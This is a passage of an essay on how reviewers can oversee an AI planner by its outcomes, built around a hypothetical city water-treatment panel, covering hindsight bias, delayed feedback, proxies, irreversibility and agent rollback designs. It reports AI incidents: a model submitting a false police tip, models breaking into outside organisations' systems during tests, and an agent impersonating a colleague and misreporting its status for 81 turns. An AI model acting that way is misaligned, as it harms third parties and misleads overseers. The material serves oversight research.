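Readers of a medical story might suspect that the doctor knew something they didn't, so another experiment used gambles with stated odds. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Learning how a rejected alternative would have turned out can therefore bias a reviewer too, because that one outcome doesn't show how good a bet the alternative was.

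In the last experiment, a class of 111 students read about a classmate who was drawing cards for both of them. Each of them won $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate first drew from a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. So the classmate who lost twice had chosen better than the one who won twice. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

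The original samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people and found the same bias. Each person saw only one version of a case.

Knowing the result also changes how predictable people think it was. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), had students read a short account of an event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Others made the same estimates after being told that one of the four had happened. The experimenter chose that ending, and it was usually false. Students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending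 a higher probability when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 more students to answer as if they did not know the ending, the average shift was still 9.2 points. The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that the British officers had learned caution after "sharp reverses".

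Attempts to replicate these results have had mixed success. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and a moderately large effect. The summaries of the two failures are so similar that they may describe the same study. These mixed results make the size of this well-known effect less certain.

If lead rises in the trial district, this bias would lead the panel to conclude that the planner should have foreseen it. If lead stays low, the panel would decide that the treatment had always been safe and would not notice that it had been lucky. The panel's members also can't rely on remembering what they expected. In a related study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later remembered giving higher probabilities than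 they really had to the things they believed had happened. The members should therefore write down their forecasts before each result arrives.

Outcomes can still be evidence about a plan, despite Baron and Hershey's findings. People in their experiments knew everything the decision maker knew, so the outcome added nothing about the quality of the decision. A reviewer of a very capable planner knows much less than the planner. The planner may have good reasons that the reviewer cannot follow, or bad ones that it conceals, and the result is some evidence of which. Baron and Hershey also count outcomes as fair evidence when the judge knows little else, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. But it is a mistake to treat one result as strong evidence when the calculation shows that it is weak.

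### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Organisations have long had to choose between judging employees on how they make decisions and judging them on the results. Laboratory research has tended to favour the first. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, business students decided how much more money to spend on a product that was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they reached the decision spent less than those who expected to be judged on its results. Fear of a bad result seems to make people defend their earlier choices.

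*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews this literature and points out blind spots, including its neglect of relationships at work. Another weakness is that laboratory sessions end before participants can learn much from being wrong.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both, or neither. People accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap widened over the months. But accountability for reasoning led people to share knowledge that helped others forecast.

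This is the best evidence in favour of judging by outcomes, but it comes from forecasting tournaments, where conditions suit that method. Forecasters answer many questions, each with a clear answer that arrives while they can still learn from it. Luck largely averages out over so many questions, and forecasters can't change the answers. The water panel would have only one plan and a few results, and the planner's actions would affect the world it is trying to predict.

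Process accountability depends heavily on the audience. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on intelligence analysts, distinguishes between answering to people whose views are known in advance and answering to people whose views are not. Earlier experiments by Tetlock had found that people drift towards what they think a known audience believes. An AI planner that learns the panel's opinions could do the same, and would score well on its reasoning even while the panel was wrong. Even noisy outcomes are a useful check on this, because the amount of lead in the water doesn't depend on what the panel believes.

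### What happened and what anyone could have expected

AI training usually doesn't account for luck in a single attempt. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "hindsight trap". Training gives two attempts with the same outcome the same reward, even if the model gave one a high chance of success and predicted that the other would fail. It therefore penalises a failure the model predicted as much as an unexpected one.

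They split the uncertainty about a result into two parts. Let y be 1 for success and 0 for failure, s the situation, a the action, and c whatever information becomes available only afterwards. Then:

Var(y | s, a) = E[Var(y | s, a, c)] + Var(E[y | s, a, c])

The first term on the right is chance, which would remain even if the planner had known c. The second comes from existing facts that the planner didn't have. Suppose the city's plan has a 50 percent chance of success as far as the planner knows, so the total variance is 0.25. Inspecting the old pipes would have changed that estimate to 90 percent if they were sound or 10 percent if they were not, each equally likely. Chance then accounts for 0.09 of the variance and the condition of the pipes for 0.16, so most of what looked like luck came from not inspecting the pipes. The panel can't learn this from the result alone, since a success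 looks the same in either case.

In this training method, after the model acts but before it sees the verdict, it predicts whether it succeeded. If the prediction and the verdict disagree, the method multiplies that attempt's training weight by 1 + α. In tests on small models, 34.2 percent of predicted successes on science questions were failures after ordinary training. Setting α to 0.5 lowered the figure to 20.9 percent, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 63.0 to 65.7 percent. Extra weight on randomly chosen attempts barely helped, but extra weight on every failure lowered the figure to 25.0 percent, so much of the gain on this task did not require the predictions.

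In a task where the model acted as a personal assistant over several turns, it made the opposite error, mostly doubting answers that were good. With α at 2, one version had the lowest overconfidence rate in its group, but it achieved this by predicting failure almost every time.

A good forecast can still disagree with the result. A planner that correctly gives a plan a 70 percent chance, and so predicts success, will be wrong three times in ten. The method would give those attempts extra weight even though they have nothing to teach. This matters little for science questions with fixed answers, but it could matter a lot for plans in which most of the uncertainty is real chance. A reviewer could better separate poor judgment from bad luck by asking the planner for probabilities and comparing many of them with what happened than by looking at any single surprise.

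### Forecasting contests, shops and trading accounts

Forecasting is one of the few activities where researchers can compare AI systems with people on many real outcomes. Even there, a raw success rate means little. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that getting every question right is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so forecasters have to be compared on the same questions.

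The forecasting website Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots several times a year. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least this large would appear about 94 percent of the time if the teams were equally good. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be ahead by as much as 6. The result rules out anything like the 20-point lead the professionals had in the second quarter of 2025, but it can't show which team is better now. The bots' apparent improvement since spring, from 1.25 points behind to 0.26, could easily be chance as well (p = 0.784).

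*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compares forecasts by four models and a bookmaker for all 104 matches of the tournament. If a forecaster gets about half of the matches right, chance alone will typically move its score by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

Tests in which models run a business produce few results. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, each model had five attempts at running a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, but its worst attempt ended at $476 and, seen alone, would have looked like a failure. The human comparison was one person who tried once. Later that year, Anthropic let a Claude model run a real shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. This was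 only one trial, but the records showed that the model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked. Those records were much better evidence of its judgment than the size of the loss.

Trading results are easy to measure but depend heavily on luck. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. When the contest ended after two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 was down about 63 percent. Each model had one account, and all of them traded the same few coins over the same days, so the ranking may largely reflect which model's style happened to suit that market. Still, losing that much in so short a time shows that GPT-5 was taking very large risks.

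A careful trader is harder to assess. Suppose a planner beats the market by 5 percent a year on average, with typical swings of 10 percent. By the standards used to compare the two planners, proving that its skill is real would take about (2.8 × 10/5)² ≈ 31 years. It could take much less time if the planner made many small, unrelated trades a day.

Several start-ups now say that their AI systems trade at a profit, and Scott Alexander grants in Astral Codex Ten that this could be luck. Selection could also explain it, even if every report is true, because firms that lost money have less reason to say so. If 100 firms with no skill each had an even chance of beating the market in any month, there would be a 54 percent chance that at least one of them beat it seven months in a row. The same thing happens when a city hires the planner with the best record. The more planners it compares, the more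 of the winner's record is likely to be luck, and the more it should expect that planner's next plan to do worse than that record.

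## Waiting for results and effects that arrive slowly

Thirty-one years of trading results might prove that a planner has skill, but a firm must decide whether to use it long before then. This is a problem for the third premise, that results arrive in time for the decision that depends on them.

Three delays separate a plan from any response to its results:

- The *effect lag* lasts from the start of the plan until the effect occurs.
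- The *detection lag* lasts from then until somebody notices the effect.
- The *action lag* lasts from then until the reviewer can do something about it.

Suppose the city's cheaper chemical takes 6 months to start corroding the pipes. The utility samples rarely, so its laboratory finds the extra lead 6 months after that. Engineers then need 3 months to buy the old chemical again and refit the pumps. The remedy comes 15 months after the switch, and residents drink the extra lead for the last 9 of those months. More frequent sampling would shorten the 9 months of exposure but not the 6 months before corrosion starts. The engineers could speed up corrosion on a test rig by using hotter water, but they would be assuming that heat accelerates the same corrosion without causing different reactions.

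Waiting for results delays a good plan's savings, but expanding without waiting lets a bad plan do harm until somebody stops it. Other people may also rely on the untested plan. For example, the city might start building a school with the expected savings.

The panel can compare some of these costs. Suppose it could switch the whole city now or try one small district for a year. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the chemical is unsafe, and it values the harm in that case at $2 million a month. If the chemical is safe, the city saves $100,000 a month.

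- Expected harm from switching now: 0.1 × 9 months × $2 million = $1.8 million
- Expected savings lost by waiting: 0.9 × 12 months × $0.1 million = $1.08 million

The panel should wait. But if more frequent sampling cut the detection lag from 6 months to 1, residents would drink the extra lead for only 4 months. The expected harm would fall to $0.8 million, and switching now would look better. This calculation is crude, because it puts a dollar price on injuries to children and leaves out the value of keeping the city's options open, but it shows that a reviewer who can detect trouble quickly has less reason to wait.

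### Washington's lead pipes

In November 2000, the plant that treats drinking water for Washington, D.C., replaced chlorine with chloramine, a disinfectant made from chlorine and ammonia. Chlorine reacts with plant matter in river water to form by-products that may cause cancer, and federal rules on them were getting stricter. The switch reduced these by-products, as the engineers had intended.

Decades of chlorine had also formed a hard layer of lead dioxide inside the city's lead pipes. That layer is stable in chlorinated water but not in water with chloramine, so it began to dissolve. Official samples for the year to June 2002 exceeded the federal action level for lead. Most residents first heard about the problem from the *Washington Post* in January 2004. In August 2004, the plant began adding orthophosphate, which forms a new protective layer inside the pipes.

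The remedy came 45 months after the change. Chemistry explains only part of that delay, because at least two years passed after the official samples had shown a problem. The utility received the warning, but neither the public nor the treatment plant responded to it quickly.

The delay also destroyed evidence. Lead leaves the blood within a few months, and when health workers tested people from the worst-affected homes in early 2004, many had already switched to bottled or filtered water. The tests found no dangerous levels, which officials took as reassuring. Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech and two colleagues later examined older records of children's blood tests and reported in 2009 that the share of very young children with high blood lead had more than quadrupled in 2001–2003, compared with 2000. A panel that looks late may therefore see a good result because the evidence of harm has disappeared.

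### Leaded petrol

The benefit of leaded petrol was obvious within seconds. In 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and drivers could buy the new fuel from 1923. Several workers who made the additive died of acute lead poisoning in 1924. These deaths showed that it was dangerous in large amounts, but it was still unclear what small amounts in exhaust would do to the public over many years.

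The US Surgeon General appointed a committee to find out whether leaded gasoline was safe. Its researchers examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, and in 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer use might reveal harm that develops more slowly, and asked for the studies to continue. The warning was right, but industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

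Slow harm is harder to detect when everyone is exposed to it. By the middle of the twentieth century, nearly everyone in the United States had lead in their blood, so doctors regarded this as normal. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that these normal levels were far above natural ones. In the 1970s, researchers linked even modest amounts of lead to lower intelligence test scores in children. Blood lead fell after the United States began to remove lead from petrol, and researchers could finally compare people's blood lead before and after the change.

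Acting on the evidence also took decades, because carmakers had designed high-compression engines that needed the additive and refineries had planned their production around it. Each new engine designed for leaded petrol made the decision to use it harder to reverse, before anyone had learned whether that decision was a good one. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021, 98 years after it first went on sale.

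### A false tip to the police

Some effects happen immediately but stay hidden. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page was on a website where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form, saying it might have information about one of the killings.

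The police learned of this from Anthropic on October 7. The effect lag was a few seconds at most, but the people affected didn't know about it for 81 days. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter prevented harm to the investigation, but it also removed the most likely way for a detective to notice that something was wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That may be true, but it was partly luck, since a more convincing tip might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person long before October.

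Anthropic had found more serious incidents that summer only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into an outside company's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations.

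Detection lag is the easiest of the three to shorten in cases like these. Computers already record what an agent does, so another program can search the records the same day for submitted forms or unexpected logins. Detection lag is harder to shorten for the water panel because corrosion doesn't appear in a log.

### What delay costs a learner

A planner that learns from results also loses something when they come late. Researchers measure the loss as *regret*, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by always using the single best option:

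Regret = (total reward from the best single option) − (total reward the learner received)

Suppose a computer at the treatment plant chooses between two doses each day. Dose A saves $100 a day and dose B saves $60. Over ten days, the computer uses A six times and B four times, saving $840. Using A every day would have saved $1,000, so its regret is $160.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how delay affects the most regret a good learner should expect. The effect depends on whether each option's average value stays the same over time.

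If they do, the problem is *stochastic*, meaning that daily results vary by chance around fixed averages. Delay then adds the same amount to the ceiling on regret, however long the run. Suppose a learner that sees each result immediately can expect to lose at most $2,000 over 2,500 days. If results come 24 days late, it may keep choosing dose B for up to 24 extra days before the evidence against B arrives. At $40 a day, this raises the ceiling by $960, to $2,960.

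In an *adversarial* problem, the rewards can change in any way, as if an opponent were choosing them, so a result that arrives 24 days late may reflect conditions that no longer exist. Joulani and colleagues handle the delay by running several copies of the learner that take turns. With a 24-day delay, 25 copies are enough for each to receive its last result before it chooses again, but each copy learns from only 100 of the 2,500 days.

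Regret in such problems typically grows with the square root of the number of turns. If the ceiling on regret for one learner without delay is 40 × √2,500 = $2,000, the ceiling for each copy over 100 turns is 40 × √100 = $400. Together, the 25 copies can lose 25 × 400 = $10,000. The delay that added $960 in the stochastic problem therefore multiplies the ceiling by five here.

These are upper limits. Joulani and colleagues believe that the contrast between adding and multiplying is real, but the only proofs they could cite that no method does better are for problems in which the learner eventually sees what every option would have earned, and the water panel never sees this.

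The city's problem is also worse than either of these in one respect, because news of savings arrives long before news of any corrosion. The stochastic result requires the length of a delay to be unrelated to how the choice turned out. A planner that learned from whatever results had arrived so far would at first get almost only successes, and would rate the chemical more and more highly when it should be waiting.

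### Drugs that improved the proxy

Instead of waiting, a reviewer can use a *proxy outcome*, an early, measurable result used in place of the later one that matters. Doctors use tumour size as a proxy for survival, and schools use test scores as one for success in later life. Even a proxy that predicts the later outcome well can be a bad way to judge a plan.

Some people develop extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. It seemed reasonable to prescribe drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, tested whether this saved lives. Investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned those for whom it did to take either the drug or a placebo.

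The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final totals after an average of 10 months as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. They break down as follows:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
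| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs had succeeded by the proxy measure in every patient who entered this comparison. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so tracking these milder problems would not have revealed the danger either.

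A doctor without a placebo group would have had trouble noticing that the drug was killing patients. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly anyway, so each death would have looked like a result of the disease the drug was supposed to treat.

The extra beats were a real sign of danger, but suppressing them didn't necessarily remove the danger, and the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. A proxy can stand in for the real outcome only if the plan affects that outcome through the proxy alone. A correlation between the two isn't enough.

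Lead at the tap is a fairly good proxy for harm to children's development, because any lead that the water delivers to a child comes through the tap. Measuring it would miss any other harm from the new treatment. In Washington, the reduction in disinfection by-products was a poor proxy for safer water, because the new disinfectant also affected health through its effect on the pipes.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

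Economists have had better results by combining several early measurements. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a method with three steps:

1. In older data that include the long-term outcome, fit a formula that predicts it from early results.
2. Apply the formula to everybody in a new experiment whose long-term outcome nobody has seen yet.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who got the treatment with the average for those who did not.

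Suppose a training programme raises first-year employment by 10 percentage points. If each extra point of first-year employment in the older data goes with half a point of long-term employment, the method predicts a long-term gain of 5 points.

The method makes three assumptions. The first is that the treated and untreated groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the early results, which was not true of the heart drugs. The third is that early results predict later ones in the same way in both sets of data. In an example from a World Bank blog post, researchers judge job training in Guatemala using work histories from Mexico, which would make the third assumption doubtful.

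Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. Officials in Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers had followed both groups for nine years. The team set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from its early ones, using a formula fitted to data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

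Over the full nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The predictions and the simpler approach of assuming that the early effect would last were as follows:

| Early data used | Gain predicted by the index | Gain if the early effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 1 year | 4.7 points | 11.0 points |
| 18 months | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
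| 3 years | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With 18 months of data, the index estimated the effect almost exactly, while the simpler approach gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect. The programme pushed people to take any job they could find, so its benefits came early and then faded. The index accounted for this fading because people in the other cities had also found jobs early and then lost them.

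The index was not always more accurate. For earnings, the true gain was $249 a quarter, but after nine months the simple estimate was $261 and the index estimate only $155. The simple estimate was still rising and reached $284 three months later, so its accuracy at nine months was a coincidence. Someone with only the early data could not have known which estimate to believe.

This is also the main difficulty with the 18-month result. The team knew 18 months was long enough because it had nine years of data to check against. In real use, researchers can't confirm from the data that the treatment works only through the early results. Athey and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails and the outcome has no natural limits, the data can't rule out a long-term effect of any size, good or bad.

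They propose building a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in many past studies. That could work well for a job-training programme if many similar ones have already been studied. It is less helpful for a new kind of plan, which a highly capable planner might propose.

The index has also worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) looked at how a company should choose which customers to target. It found that after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Targeting that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform what the company was already doing.

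### When plans outpace results

Large websites already make changes much faster than they can learn the long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the consensus of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities who met at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months, although the companies care about results over quarters or years.

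Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year. If the company wanted to know each test's effect after six months, it would be waiting for about 12,500 results at any time.

The experts thought that a change that helps early on rarely turns out to be harmful later. In a study of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Two months is still a short time, though, and there is little systematic public evidence over longer periods. Teams also tend to stop a test early when the change is obviously bad, so they have little evidence about how the effects of bad changes develop.

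Most known cases in which an early effect later reversed involve content quality. Facebook turned off some of its protections against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. These users were more active by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months. In both cases, a reviewer who relied on the first month's figures would have made the wrong decision.

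A proxy can stop predicting an outcome once it is used as a target. Suppose people who visit an app on day 7 are more likely to still be using it on day 60. A team could send everybody a notification on day 7, which would raise visits that day without making anybody more likely to stay. The visit count would be correct, but it would no longer predict how many people stay. A capable planner rewarded for a proxy would search for such plans more thoroughly than any product team.

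AI planners could put cities, hospitals and laboratories in the same position as the websites. The number of plans whose results are still unknown is:

(plans started per year) × (years until the results arrive)

If the water utility makes one important change a year and the full effects take three years to appear, it has three untested changes running at a time. If an AI planner proposes a change every week and the panel approves them all, it has 156. Even if only 2 percent of the changes are harmful, about three harmful ones will usually be running at once, and the panel won't know which. Joulani and colleagues found that the number of results still outstanding matters most for how well their methods perform. A faster planner raises that number even if each result takes just as long to arrive.

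When the results do arrive, the panel will have trouble telling which of many overlapping changes caused them, as Popper warned. AI companies also release new models every few months, so the city may have replaced its planner several times by then. The panel would still learn something about the water, but little about whether to trust the current planner. Developers face a similar shortage when they train systems for long tasks, where outcome data is hard or impossible to get.

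Judging plans by outcomes doesn't slow down work whose results arrive quickly. A program passes or fails a test within seconds, and a computer can check a formal proof soon after a planner writes it. AI can also shorten other delays by watching sensors, reading records and preparing a remedy in advance. But some effects of lead exposure appear only as a child grows up, and AI can't speed that up.

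The panel could instead limit how many untested changes run at once. If it allows four at a time and each takes three years to judge, the utility can start about 1.3 a year, however fast the planner works. This loses much of the benefit of a fast planner, so the panel would apply the limit only to changes whose worst effects could be slow to appear, and let through those whose effects are quick and easy to check. The panel would still have to predict which changes could have slow effects.

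Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable because they show which proxies to trust. At least seven of the platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer. The city could run its own long test by keeping one district on the old chemical for several years after the rest has switched. That district would forgo its share of the savings if the new water was safe, but the panel could compare the rest of the city with it if lead began to rise in the fourth year.

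## Effects that cannot be undone

If lead began to rise in the fourth year, the city could go back to its old chemical and the water would become safe again, but the harm to children who had already drunk the contaminated water would remain. A stopping rule prevents further harm but does not repair harm already done. Under the fourth premise of the case for judging by results, harm along the way is acceptable only if it is small or somebody can undo it. *Rollback* restores the state that existed before an action, and *damage confinement* limits in advance how much harm the action can do.

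### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible decision calls for extra caution, even from somebody who doesn't mind taking risks. Their example was the development of wild land. Claude Henry, also an economist, published a similar argument the same year.

Suppose the city can't reverse a full switch to the new chemical because the utility would have to sell its old equipment. Switching now brings a gain of 1 today. Later effects are worth +10 if the chemical is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and −12 if it is bad. The city's choices are:

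- Switch now: 1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 2.2
- Wait, learn nothing, then switch: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2
- Wait, learn the truth, then switch only if the chemical is good: 0.6 × 10 = 6

The *option value* is the amount that learning before the decision adds to the value of waiting, 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. It equals the expected harm that the city avoids, 0.4 × 12. A panel that compared only the first two lines would switch now to gain the extra 1, but subtracting the option value turns that advantage into a disadvantage of 3.8.

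The result depends on irreversibility. If the city could switch back without lasting harm as soon as it learned the truth, switching now would be worth 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7, and the city would only lose the first gain by waiting.

The third line assumes that the city will learn the truth while it waits. That may be reasonable for wild land, because people can learn how much they value a forest without cutting it down. But people learn about a water treatment mostly by using it. If nobody tries the chemical, the panel will know no more next year than it does now, and waiting is worth only 1.2. Waiting can still be worthwhile if another city tries the chemical first, but then that city's residents bear the risk.

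The obvious alternative is to try the chemical on a tenth of the city first. Suppose the harm shrinks in proportion and the trial always reveals the truth. Leaving out the trial's small savings, the plan is worth 6 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 5.52, nearly as much as learning the truth without harm. If the trial misses half of the bad cases, the value falls to 3.36, which is still better than switching now. These averages treat permanent harm to children in the trial district as a modest deduction, and the panel might reasonably reject that treatment.

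Some small trials do large-scale harm. In 1935, Australian scientists brought roughly a hundred cane toads to Queensland to eat the beetles that damaged sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and there are now millions of cane toads in Australia. Computer worms and published instructions for making a weapon can also spread widely from a few copies, so keeping the initial release small offers no protection.

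Waiting can also do permanent harm. If Washington had kept using chlorine for longer, the chlorine by-products might have caused cancers that nobody could undo. A panel that applies the option-value argument only to the new plan will be biased towards whatever the city already does.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early on, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive, as happened with leaded petrol.

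He advised people to prefer decisions they can correct, which means looking for ones whose errors are quick to discover and cheap to fix. The city could follow this advice by keeping the old dosing equipment in working order instead of selling it. It would give up the money from the sale to keep the option that Arrow, Fisher and Henry valued.

Dependence can also make a reversible plan irreversible. Suppose the city's planner runs the treatment plant well for five years, and the engineers who could run it by hand retire without successors. Nobody would then know how to run the plant by hand, even though the pumps would still accept manual commands.

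People often know more early on than the dilemma suggests. The committee that cleared leaded petrol had warned of slow harm, so some of the later damage came from ignoring that forecast.

### Running first and checking afterwards

Rollback is most promising in software, because a computer can save an exact copy of a file before changing it. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system with undo, grouped commits and damage confinement to make it safer to check a language model's actions after they have run.

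When a user asks for an action on an online service, such as sending a Slack message, GoEx looks up the reverse action in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this offers no guarantee, but aim for the model to be wrong at most once about each action. Even one mistake may be too many if the action deletes the only copy of something. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and limit the system to actions they know how to reverse.

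GoEx can undo changes to databases and files in two ways. With *reversal*, the model writes a command that should cancel the first one, and GoEx tries both commands on a miniature copy in a sealed-off environment before relying on them. The model also writes the miniature database and the test for files, so a misunderstanding can affect the action, the undo and the check on the undo. With *versioning*, GoEx uses the database's built-in ability to hold a change open until the user accepts it, or saves successive versions of files with Git, a version-control program. Versioning gives firmer guarantees, but it uses more computing resources and can make other people wait for access to the database.

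Saving the state after every action would take a lot of storage, so Patil and colleagues propose grouping related actions and saving only at certain points, which they call commits. A user can also require a task to be all or nothing, so that if one step fails, everything returns to its starting state. Larger groups take less storage, but undoing one bad action also undoes the good ones saved with it.

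When an action cannot be undone, damage confinement limits the possible harm by restricting what the agent can access. For example, a user might allow an agent to read email but not send it. GoEx checks which service the user's request mentions and gives the agent access only to that service, so a request to send a Slack message does not give the agent access to the user's bank account. This check is crude, and it does not stop the agent from sending an embarrassing message on Slack.

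Patil and colleagues present a design but don't measure how often its undo actions work. They also concede that results are not always the best thing to check. They suggest that tasting a cake tells people more than reading its recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Tasting suits cakes partly because a bad mouthful does no harm, whereas a bad outcome in the city's case could harm residents.

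### Rollback since GoEx

Few AI agents have any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found it in 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can correct a fact in an agent's memory or undo a half-finished task. Systems that can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, are even rarer.

Several newer designs use techniques from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step when it draws up a plan, and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. An agent that booked a flight and then a hotel, but couldn't get a visa, would cancel the hotel and then the flight. STRATUS limits an agent to short groups of actions, keeps a list of what the agent has done, and reverses any group that worsens a measure of severity.

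Before the agent acts, *POLAR* searches the available tools for a sequence that would reverse the proposed action, and it blocks actions that seem too hard to reverse. Like Althoubi's checks on edits and commands, this requires little foresight, because the system has to predict only whether the action can be undone.

*Cordon* (Chen, 2026) delays some actions so that they don't have to be undone. An agent works on a separate copy of the user's data, while its outgoing messages and payments wait in an outbox. After checking the whole task, the system saves the changes and releases the messages and payments. This delay lets someone catch a wrong address before an email is sent, but they can still only predict what the recipient will do with the email.

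When an agent acts on someone else's service, that service may have to provide the undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services offer an undo with each action and state its limits. For example, some actions might be reversible only for a limited time, and a cloud company might let a customer cancel a rented server but not refund the payment.

An agent that returns to an earlier state can also repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both the agent's working context and its environment, and keeps a record of what the agent learned from earlier attempts. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyze the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. By the model's count, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs, while in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would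 have repeated.

In one reported case, an agent at a simulated company needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have left the account under the wrong name. An agent restored to an earlier state can also repeat payments that have already gone through. Ordinary software prevents this by recognising the duplicate request, but a language model may word its request differently the second time.

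Undoing a mistake also depends on somebody noticing it. In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. More saved copies would not have helped an agent that ignored this evidence. The same AI model judged the runs, so both percentages are only rough estimates.

### What exact restoration requires

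An undo button does not guarantee that an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

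GoEx counts deleting a Slack message as undoing it. Under the third requirement, deleting a message sent to outsiders is not enough, because they may already have read it.

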